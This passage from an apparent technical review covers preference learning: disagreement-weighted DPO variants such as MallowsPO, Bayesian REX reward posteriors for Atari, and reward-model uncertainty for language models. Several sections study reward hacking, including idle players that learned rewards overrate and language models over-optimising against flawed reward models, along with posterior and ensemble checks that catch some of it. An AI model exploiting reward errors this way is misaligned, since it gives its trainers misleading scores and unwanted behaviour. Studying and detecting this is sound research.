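Chen and colleagues first looked at how the weights vary. For film reviews from IMDB, where the task was to continue a review in a positive tone, nearly all the weights lay between 0.8 and 1.2. For dialogues from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless answers, the weights were more spread out and skewed. The researchers conclude that people's preferences are more dispersed in dialogue. This is plausible, but the figures show only that the model's entropy varies more there.

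The performance results fit this pattern. On film reviews, where the weights barely vary, the Spearman variant performed about as well as DPO. The Kendall variant reached the same accuracy while staying closer to the reference model. It also did better than DPO in a small simulation with five options and 16 comparisons, where DPO tended to put all the probability on one option. The simulation had no prompts and a fixed dispersion, so that advantage came from the shape of the Kendall formula, not from weighting.

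For dialogue, the researchers used MallowsPO to train Pythia, a model with 2.8 billion parameters, on the Anthropic data. GPT-4 then compared this model's answers with those of a version trained with DPO. The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred the MallowsPO answer, with each tie counted as half a win.

| Test questions | β | Spearman variant | Kendall variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic dialogues | 0.1 | 57.7% | 53.3% |
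| Anthropic dialogues | 0.5 | 50.7% | 54.3% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.1 | 54.4% | 55.8% |
| Stack Exchange | 0.5 | 55.0% | 61.1% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.1 | 53.3% | 54.3% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 0.5 | 56.0% | 56.7% |

MallowsPO won more than half the time in all twelve cases. Judging by the percentages, each test probably had at most a few hundred questions, so many of the individual differences could be due to chance, but coming out ahead in every case is some evidence of a real gain.

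With a larger model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the gains were smaller. On AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark of 805 instructions, the win rate, corrected for answer length, rose from 42.6% to 43.1%. The same weights raised the win rates of two other training methods, IPO from 43.4% to 44.7% and SimPO from 50.0% to 51.9%. Each figure has a standard deviation of about 0.8 points. A reward model chose the best and worst of five answers for each training pair, so these gains can't come from accounting for disagreement between annotators.

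Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they have not yet explained why MallowsPO does better. Shuffling the weights among the prompts would help explain it, because if the gain remained, it could not depend on which prompts have high entropy.

*RainbowPO* (Zhao, Winata and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up from an overlapping group, found little benefit from the weights alone. Adding them to a well-tuned DPO lowered the length-corrected win rate from 41.9% to 41.1% with GPT-4 as the judge, but raised it from 57.8% to 60.1% with Llama-3-70B. In combination with three other changes, including dividing each answer's log-probability ratio by the answer's length, the weights raised the GPT-4 figure from 48.5% to 51.7%. The benefit therefore depends on the rest of the training method.

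### Using annotators' votes

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, base their weights on real votes. They estimate each annotator's reliability, infer the most likely correct label for each pair and drop pairs that they infer to be ties. They then calculate the entropy H of the remaining votes, giving reliable annotators more influence, and multiply the DPO loss by

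½ · (tanh(1 − H) + 1)

For equally reliable annotators, a unanimous vote has H = 0 and a weight of 0.88, while a 3–2 vote has H = 0.97 and a weight of 0.51. This factor is outside the logarithm, unlike the one in MallowsPO, so it changes a pair's influence relative to other pairs but not the best margin for that pair alone.

Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref and tested the labels and the weights separately. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and win rates on Arena-Hard, a set of harder requests.

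| Training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 35.6% | 43.7% |
| Agreement weights only | 35.8% | 42.5% |
| Inferred labels only | 37.5% | 45.4% |
| Both | 38.3% | 46.6% |

Most of the gain comes from the inferred labels, which made 29% of pairs ties, compared with 12% under simple voting. Weighting by agreement adds about one point and has no clear benefit without them. Using 1 − H as the weight, which gives pairs with a 3–2 vote almost no weight, did no better than ordinary DPO on AlpacaEval 2. Removing the pairs annotators felt least confident about raised the two win rates to 36.1% and 45.2%. *RE-PO* (2025), the reliability method mentioned earlier, raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate on the same dataset from 36.7% to 41.1%.

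Most datasets don't have several votes per pair, so other recent methods still rely on models. *SP^2DPO* (2026) asks several language models how large the difference between two answers is and how confident they are, then uses their responses to set how strongly to train on each pair. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, use the margin of the model being trained. If the margin strongly contradicts a label, they mostly reverse the label, and if it is close to the average, they give more weight to treating the pair as a tie. Across 57 combinations of model, dataset and benchmark, their method won an average of 60.5% of comparisons with DPO, and the next-best method won 55.5%. *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) also uses the model to correct labels that it contradicts. Like the trust values described earlier, such methods can correct careless labels but may also reverse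 a minority's sincere preferences.

Khorasani and colleagues train a small network to predict a noise scale from the prompt, using the errors of models that were not trained on that prompt. They warn that the scale may reflect those models' errors as well as disagreement between people. Their best version won 65% to 68% of comparisons with DPO, but it also uses preference strength and corrects for length, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the noise scale.

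More accurate estimates of disagreement would not settle how to use them. Zhang and colleagues found that more than 75% of disagreements involved factors such as length, complexity or an unclear prompt, and they attribute most disagreements to individual preferences rather than errors. When people prefer different responses for these reasons, giving the pair a lower weight makes the model learn less from it without serving either group better. If the model asked users how much detail they want, it could serve both groups.

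## Inferring a distribution over reward functions from ranked game play

*Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) presents Bayesian REX, a method that infers a posterior over reward functions for Atari video games. MallowsPO, which came four years later, produces no posterior. In Bayesian REX, the ranked items are recordings of play. A reward function gives a number to each moment of a game, and a recording's score is the sum of these numbers.

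In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir proposed a Bayesian method for inferring what a demonstrator wants from their actions. To judge a candidate reward, the method must work out how an ideal player would act under it. For an Atari game, this takes more than ten hours of training on a graphics processor, and a random walk over rewards needs thousands of candidates. In 2019, T-REX avoided this step by using the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward to ranked recordings, but it returned only one reward. Bayesian REX uses the same formula to sample many rewards.

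### Scoring play that nobody has ranked

A neural network turns each moment s of a game, represented by four successive screen images, into 64 numbers φ(s), called features. The reward at that moment is their weighted sum, w·φ(s). A whole recording's score is w·Φ, where Φ is the sum of φ(s) over the recording. The network stays fixed, so the posterior covers only the 64 weights. Scoring a new recording requires only its features.

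Brown and colleagues trained the network on the same recordings, with the game score hidden. It learned to predict the action taken between two moments, how much time separated them, what would happen next and which of two recordings ranked higher. It also learned to redraw the screen from its 64 numbers.

The likelihood of the preferences is

P(preferences | w) = Π σ(β · (w·Φ_j − w·Φ_i))

where the product runs over all pairs in which recording j ranked above recording i, and σ is the function from the Bradley–Terry formula. The researchers set β, which measures the reliability of the preferences, to 1. They fixed the length of w at 1, meaning that the squared weights add up to one. The prior treats all such vectors equally, except that it excludes any that give the lowest-ranked recording a negative score.

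Sampling uses a standard accept-or-reject random walk. Each proposal adds a little random noise to every weight, then rescales the weight vector to length 1.

Because the network is fixed, the computer calculates Φ once for each recording and stores the result. If each proposal changed the whole network, it would have to run every moment of every recording through the network again. With the stored values, scoring a proposal on 12 recordings takes 12 × 64 = 768 multiplications. A laptop generated 100,000 samples in about five minutes, or 3 milliseconds each.

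### Two rewards that fit equally well

Suppose a shooting game has two features, hits and survival time. Someone has ranked three recordings, giving the preferences B ≻ A and C ≻ B. In a new recording, D, the player hides for a long time and never fires.

| Recording | Hits | Survival | Score if only hits count | Score if only survival counts | Score with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
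| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.8 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 4.2 |
| D | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 7.1 |

The hits-only reward, w = (1, 0), gives each preference a probability of σ(1) = 0.73, so its likelihood is 0.73² = 0.53. The survival-only reward, w = (0, 1), has the same likelihood. But D is the worst recording under the first reward and the best under the second. The data cannot distinguish the two rewards because hits and survival always rose together.

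The best-fitting reward gives both features a weight of 0.71 and has a likelihood of 0.65. A developer who kept only this reward would train a player to hide. D also has the higher posterior mean score, at 5.0 against 3.0 for C. But D is riskier, because the posterior includes rewards such as w = (0.87, −0.50), which penalise survival and still have a likelihood of 0.35. The 5th percentile of D's score is therefore −5.0, compared with 0.6 for C.

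If someone also ranked D below A, that would largely settle which reward function explains the rankings, because that preference has probability 0.73 under the hits-only reward and about 0.0001 under the survival-only one.

### Five Atari games

For each of five games, Brown and colleagues used 12 recordings of a partly trained program. Ranking these by true game score gave 66 pairwise preferences, all correct. They ran 200,000 steps of the walk, discarded the first 5,000 and kept every twentieth step after that. They then trained new players on the posterior mean reward and on the most probable (MAP) reward. The table gives average scores over 30 games.

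| Game | Best recording | Mean reward | MAP reward | T-REX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 5,505 | 5,870 | 3,336 |
| Breakout | 32 | 391 | 393 | 221 |
| Enduro | 84 | 488 | 135 | 587 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 735 | 606 | 747 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,119 | 961 | 1,033 |

Players trained on the mean reward beat the best recording in every game and beat T-REX in three. Not all of the gain over T-REX can be attributed to averaging over the posterior, because in Beam Rider and Breakout the MAP reward, a single reward like T-REX's, beat T-REX by just as much. T-REX also used different features and passed rewards to the player differently. Averaging clearly helped in Enduro, where the MAP reward did badly.

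### Catching players that exploit the reward

Longer games usually had higher scores, so a learned reward function might reward a player just for staying alive. The researchers tested this with a player that never acts. They averaged each player's features over 100 games, scored those averages under every sampled reward function, and took the mean and 5th percentile of the scores. The table compares the idle player with the best of four partly trained players.

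| Game | Player | Mean prediction | 5th percentile | True score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | Partly trained | 57.6 | 31.5 | 2,587 |
| Beam Rider | Idle | 102.5 | −1,557.1 | 0 |
| Breakout | Partly trained | 13.9 | 6.2 | 41 |
| Breakout | Idle | 41.2 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Breakout | Trained on MAP reward | 98.2 | −370.2 | 401 |
| Seaquest | Partly trained | 55.8 | 25.3 | 888 |
| Seaquest | Idle | 2,471.6 | 842.5 | 0 |

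In Beam Rider the check worked: the mean favoured the idle player, and the 5th percentile revealed the error. In Breakout it wrongly flagged the best player, which had reached layers of bricks that no recording showed. In Seaquest it failed, since even the 5th percentile put the idle player far ahead.

Adding more rankings fixed both failures. In Seaquest, adding one low-ranked recording of idle play lowered the idle player's 5th percentile to −578. In Breakout, the researchers added a recording of the best player, ranked above the original 12, and one of the idle player, ranked below them. The best player's 5th percentile rose to 289 and the idle player's fell to −13.5. The posterior was useful for choosing which recordings to show a judge, but in Seaquest someone first had to think of testing an idle player.

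One of the researchers also played Space Invaders in eight styles. Hiding without shooting had a higher 5th percentile than shooting only some of the aliens, because the hiding player survived longer. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps, the three highest-scoring styles had the three highest mean predictions.

They compared the posterior with two approximations that need less computation. One was an ensemble of five T-REX networks trained from different starting points, whose disagreement measures uncertainty. The other was dropout, which switches off random parts of one network and records how the score changes. Dropout gave the idle player a higher 5th percentile than all four partly trained players in Breakout, Enduro and Seaquest. The ensemble placed the idle player below all four in every game, including Seaquest, where Bayesian REX had failed. But in three games the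 ensemble's 5th percentile was lower for the best partly trained player than for the worst, so it was a poor guide to ordinary differences in skill.

### Approximate posteriors for language models

Recent work on language models mostly replaces the random walk with faster approximations. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four:

- an ensemble of small networks that all read the same fixed embeddings;
- an ensemble that also adjusts the language model itself, through small trainable additions known as LoRA adapters;
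- dropout in a model trained with DPO;
- a Bayesian linear head, which keeps the embeddings fixed and infers a posterior over the weights.

The Bayesian linear head is the closest to Bayesian REX. It finds the most probable weights and fits a normal distribution around them, a method known as the Laplace approximation. The uncertainty of an answer with embedding z is then

u = √(zᵀ H⁻¹ z), where H = Σ (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + λI

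The sum runs over the comparisons, z⁺ and z⁻ are the embeddings of the preferred and rejected answers, and λ sets the strength of the prior. Uncertainty is high in directions in which the compared answers never differed. In the shooting game, with λ = 1, u is 1.9 for recording C and 7.7 for D.

In *RewardUQ*, the linear head performed best in most settings, but the ensemble of small networks did better on one of the three training datasets. The starting model mattered more than the choice of method. Methods with fixed embeddings did much better when the embeddings came from a model already trained to predict preferences.

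In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Biyik (2026) instead update an approximate posterior over a network's weights as each preference arrives. They report better calibration and lower running time than other Bayesian methods, but they tested on simulated control tasks rather than language models.

### Intervals for rewards from varied annotators

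Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, calculate confidence intervals for rewards learned from people of varying reliability. Their reward is again a weighted sum of fixed features. They multiply the difference between two rewards by a reliability that depends on the annotator's age, education and other background. For an answer with features φ and estimated reward r̂, the 95% interval is

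r̂ ± 1.96 · √(φᵀSφ / n)

where n is the number of comparisons and S measures how uncertain the weights are, allowing for the need to estimate reliability too. In simulations with three features and 200 to 600 comparisons, between 92% and 95% of the intervals contained the true reward.

They then applied the method to 42,306 pairs judged by 1,500 people, using 2,048 features from a small language model. Two film reviews had estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, with an interval for the difference from −1.14 to 1.18, so they were treated as tied. Two responses to a request for a Bloody Mary recipe had estimated rewards of 1.445 and −0.101, with an interval from 0.38 to 2.71, which made the first a clear winner. But the winner was a recipe for a different drink, made with tequila, while the loser named the right ingredients and then drifted into unrelated messages. An interval measures how well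 the data determine the learned reward, but that reward may still not reflect what the user asked for.

The intervals for differences between rewards are also probably too wide when the answers have similar features. Liu and colleagues add the variances of the two rewards as if their errors were independent, because the answers come from different language models. But both rewards use the same estimated weights, so their errors are correlated.

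### Penalising uncertain rewards

Reward over-optimisation is a language model's drift towards answers that its reward model overrates. Researchers often measure it with a second, stronger "gold" reward model that stands in for human judgement. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) credits Gao and colleagues with showing in 2023 that the two reward models' scores diverge as training continues.

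A natural remedy is to lower the reward when it is uncertain. Suppose that five reward models give one answer the scores 3, 3, 3, 3 and −1, and all give another answer 2. The first has the higher average, 2.2, but its lowest score is −1, so a worst-case rule picks the second. A compromise subtracts a multiple of the variance from the average. Hahami and colleagues derive all three rules from one formula:

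r̃ = −β · log E[exp(−r/β)] ≈ mean − variance/(2β)

Here E is the average over the reward models, and β is the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference model. With β = 1, the exact value for the first answer is 0.54 and the approximation gives 0.6. With β = 0.1, the exact value is −0.84 but the approximation gives −13.8, far below any of the five scores. The researchers recommend the approximation as a default for small ensembles, but it can be far too harsh when β is small, as here.

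The minus sign comes from assuming that an adversary picks an unfavourable reward. Hahami and colleagues also derive a Bayesian version that averages over the uncertainty instead. This version has a plus sign, so uncertainty raises the reward. Caution is therefore a separate choice that does not follow from the posterior alone.

Liu and colleagues tested a penalty on best-of-N sampling, in which a language model writes N answers and the reward model picks one. Their cautious version picks the answer with the highest lower bound. The table gives the average gold score of the chosen answers.

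| N | Highest estimate | Highest lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 253.0 | 254.7 |
| 40 | 294.7 | 299.8 |
| 60 | 276.2 | 281.9 |
| 80 | 258.9 | 261.6 |
| 128 | 244.3 | 249.7 |

The lower bound did better every time, and in 12 of 15 further comparisons using other versions of best-of-N. But the gains were about 1% to 2%, and the penalty did not stop over-optimisation. Between N = 40 and N = 128, the gold score fell by about 50 points under both rules.

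Other studies found larger benefits. According to Hahami and colleagues, Coste and colleagues (2024) found that cautious rules for ensembles reduced exploitation of reward errors, and Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) reached similar conclusions. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (2026) cites work in which a Laplace approximation over LoRA adapters reduced over-optimisation in best-of-N sampling. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which ensembles of LoRA adapters protected better than ensembles that varied only the final layer.

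However, the members of an ensemble share some errors, and the ensemble cannot flag an error they all make. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reports that ensembles are more robust when their members start to differ at the first stage of training, but that even these ensembles don't eliminate the problem.

### What active querying saved

The same uncertainty can guide which answers people compare. In *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference*, Cercola, Capretti and Formentin (2025) used a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a very small language model (70 million parameters). For each prompt, they picked one answer that scored highly under a reward drawn from the posterior, and a second answer that was either strong or hard to compare with the first.

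After 1,400 comparisons, the reward model was right on 59.7% of test pairs, compared with 56.1% when the training pairs were chosen at random. After 3,500, the figures were 63.5% and 54.9%. Chance may have inflated the second gap, because the result comes from a single run and random selection did worse than it had with fewer comparisons. Cercola and colleagues also report the best of five settings, though all five beat random selection in both tests. Another reward model, rather than people, supplied the judgements.

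*ActiveUltraFeedback* (Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) worked on a larger scale. For each prompt, 30 language models wrote answers, an ensemble estimated each answer's reward and uncertainty, and the method sent one pair to a judge. With as little as one sixth of the annotations, the resulting data matched or beat data collected by fixed rules. The most successful rules chose pairs that might differ greatly in quality. Rules for ranking a fixed set of items tend to choose close pairs instead, but a language model seems to learn more from a clear contrast. The judge was again a language model, so the saving in human effort remains untested.

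Using an ensemble's uncertainty to choose comparisons does not always help. In a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving, described in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, it worked no better than choosing at random. The estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to the reward model's actual errors, partly because all the ensemble's members came from the same language model.

### Missing features and misplaced confidence

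A posterior over weights does not include uncertainty about features the network never learned. Suppose the network for the shooting game had learned only the sum of hits and survival. Recordings A, C and D would have the values 2, 6 and 10. The weight could only be 1 or −1, and the prior excludes −1 because it would make A's score negative. The posterior would therefore assign probability 1 to D being best. Something similar may have happened in Seaquest, but a new ranking was enough to correct the problem there, so the features did distinguish idle play from real play.

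Brown and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds are safe only if the features are good, the walk explores the posterior quickly and the preferences are accurate. They leave the problem of detecting missing features to future work. Adjusting the language model as well as the final layer lets the features vary, which may explain why ensembles of LoRA adapters protected better.

The preference model can also create false confidence. Like ordinary reward-model training, Bayesian REX counts all 66 pairs from one ranking of 12 recordings as separate evidence, so the posterior is probably too narrow. More data would not help if the Bradley–Terry model is wrong. If thousands more people voted like the five annotators, most of whom preferred A, a posterior over Bradley–Terry scores would put almost all its probability on B having the highest reward.

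Calibration tests can expose some of these errors. In *RewardUQ*, predicted probabilities differed from observed frequencies by less than 10 percentage points on average. Small models' firm predictions were slightly overconfident, and the researchers attribute the shrinking benefit of larger models to overconfidence. However, they did not train language models with these rewards, and a reward model's uncertainty matters most for the unusual answers that such training produces. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, adds that methods for choosing comparisons often depend on local approximations whose quality researchers have not fully studied. One could check these approximations by running a full random walk over the last layer's weights, as Bayesian REX does, and comparing the resulting posterior with the approximate one on answers that the trained model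 produces.
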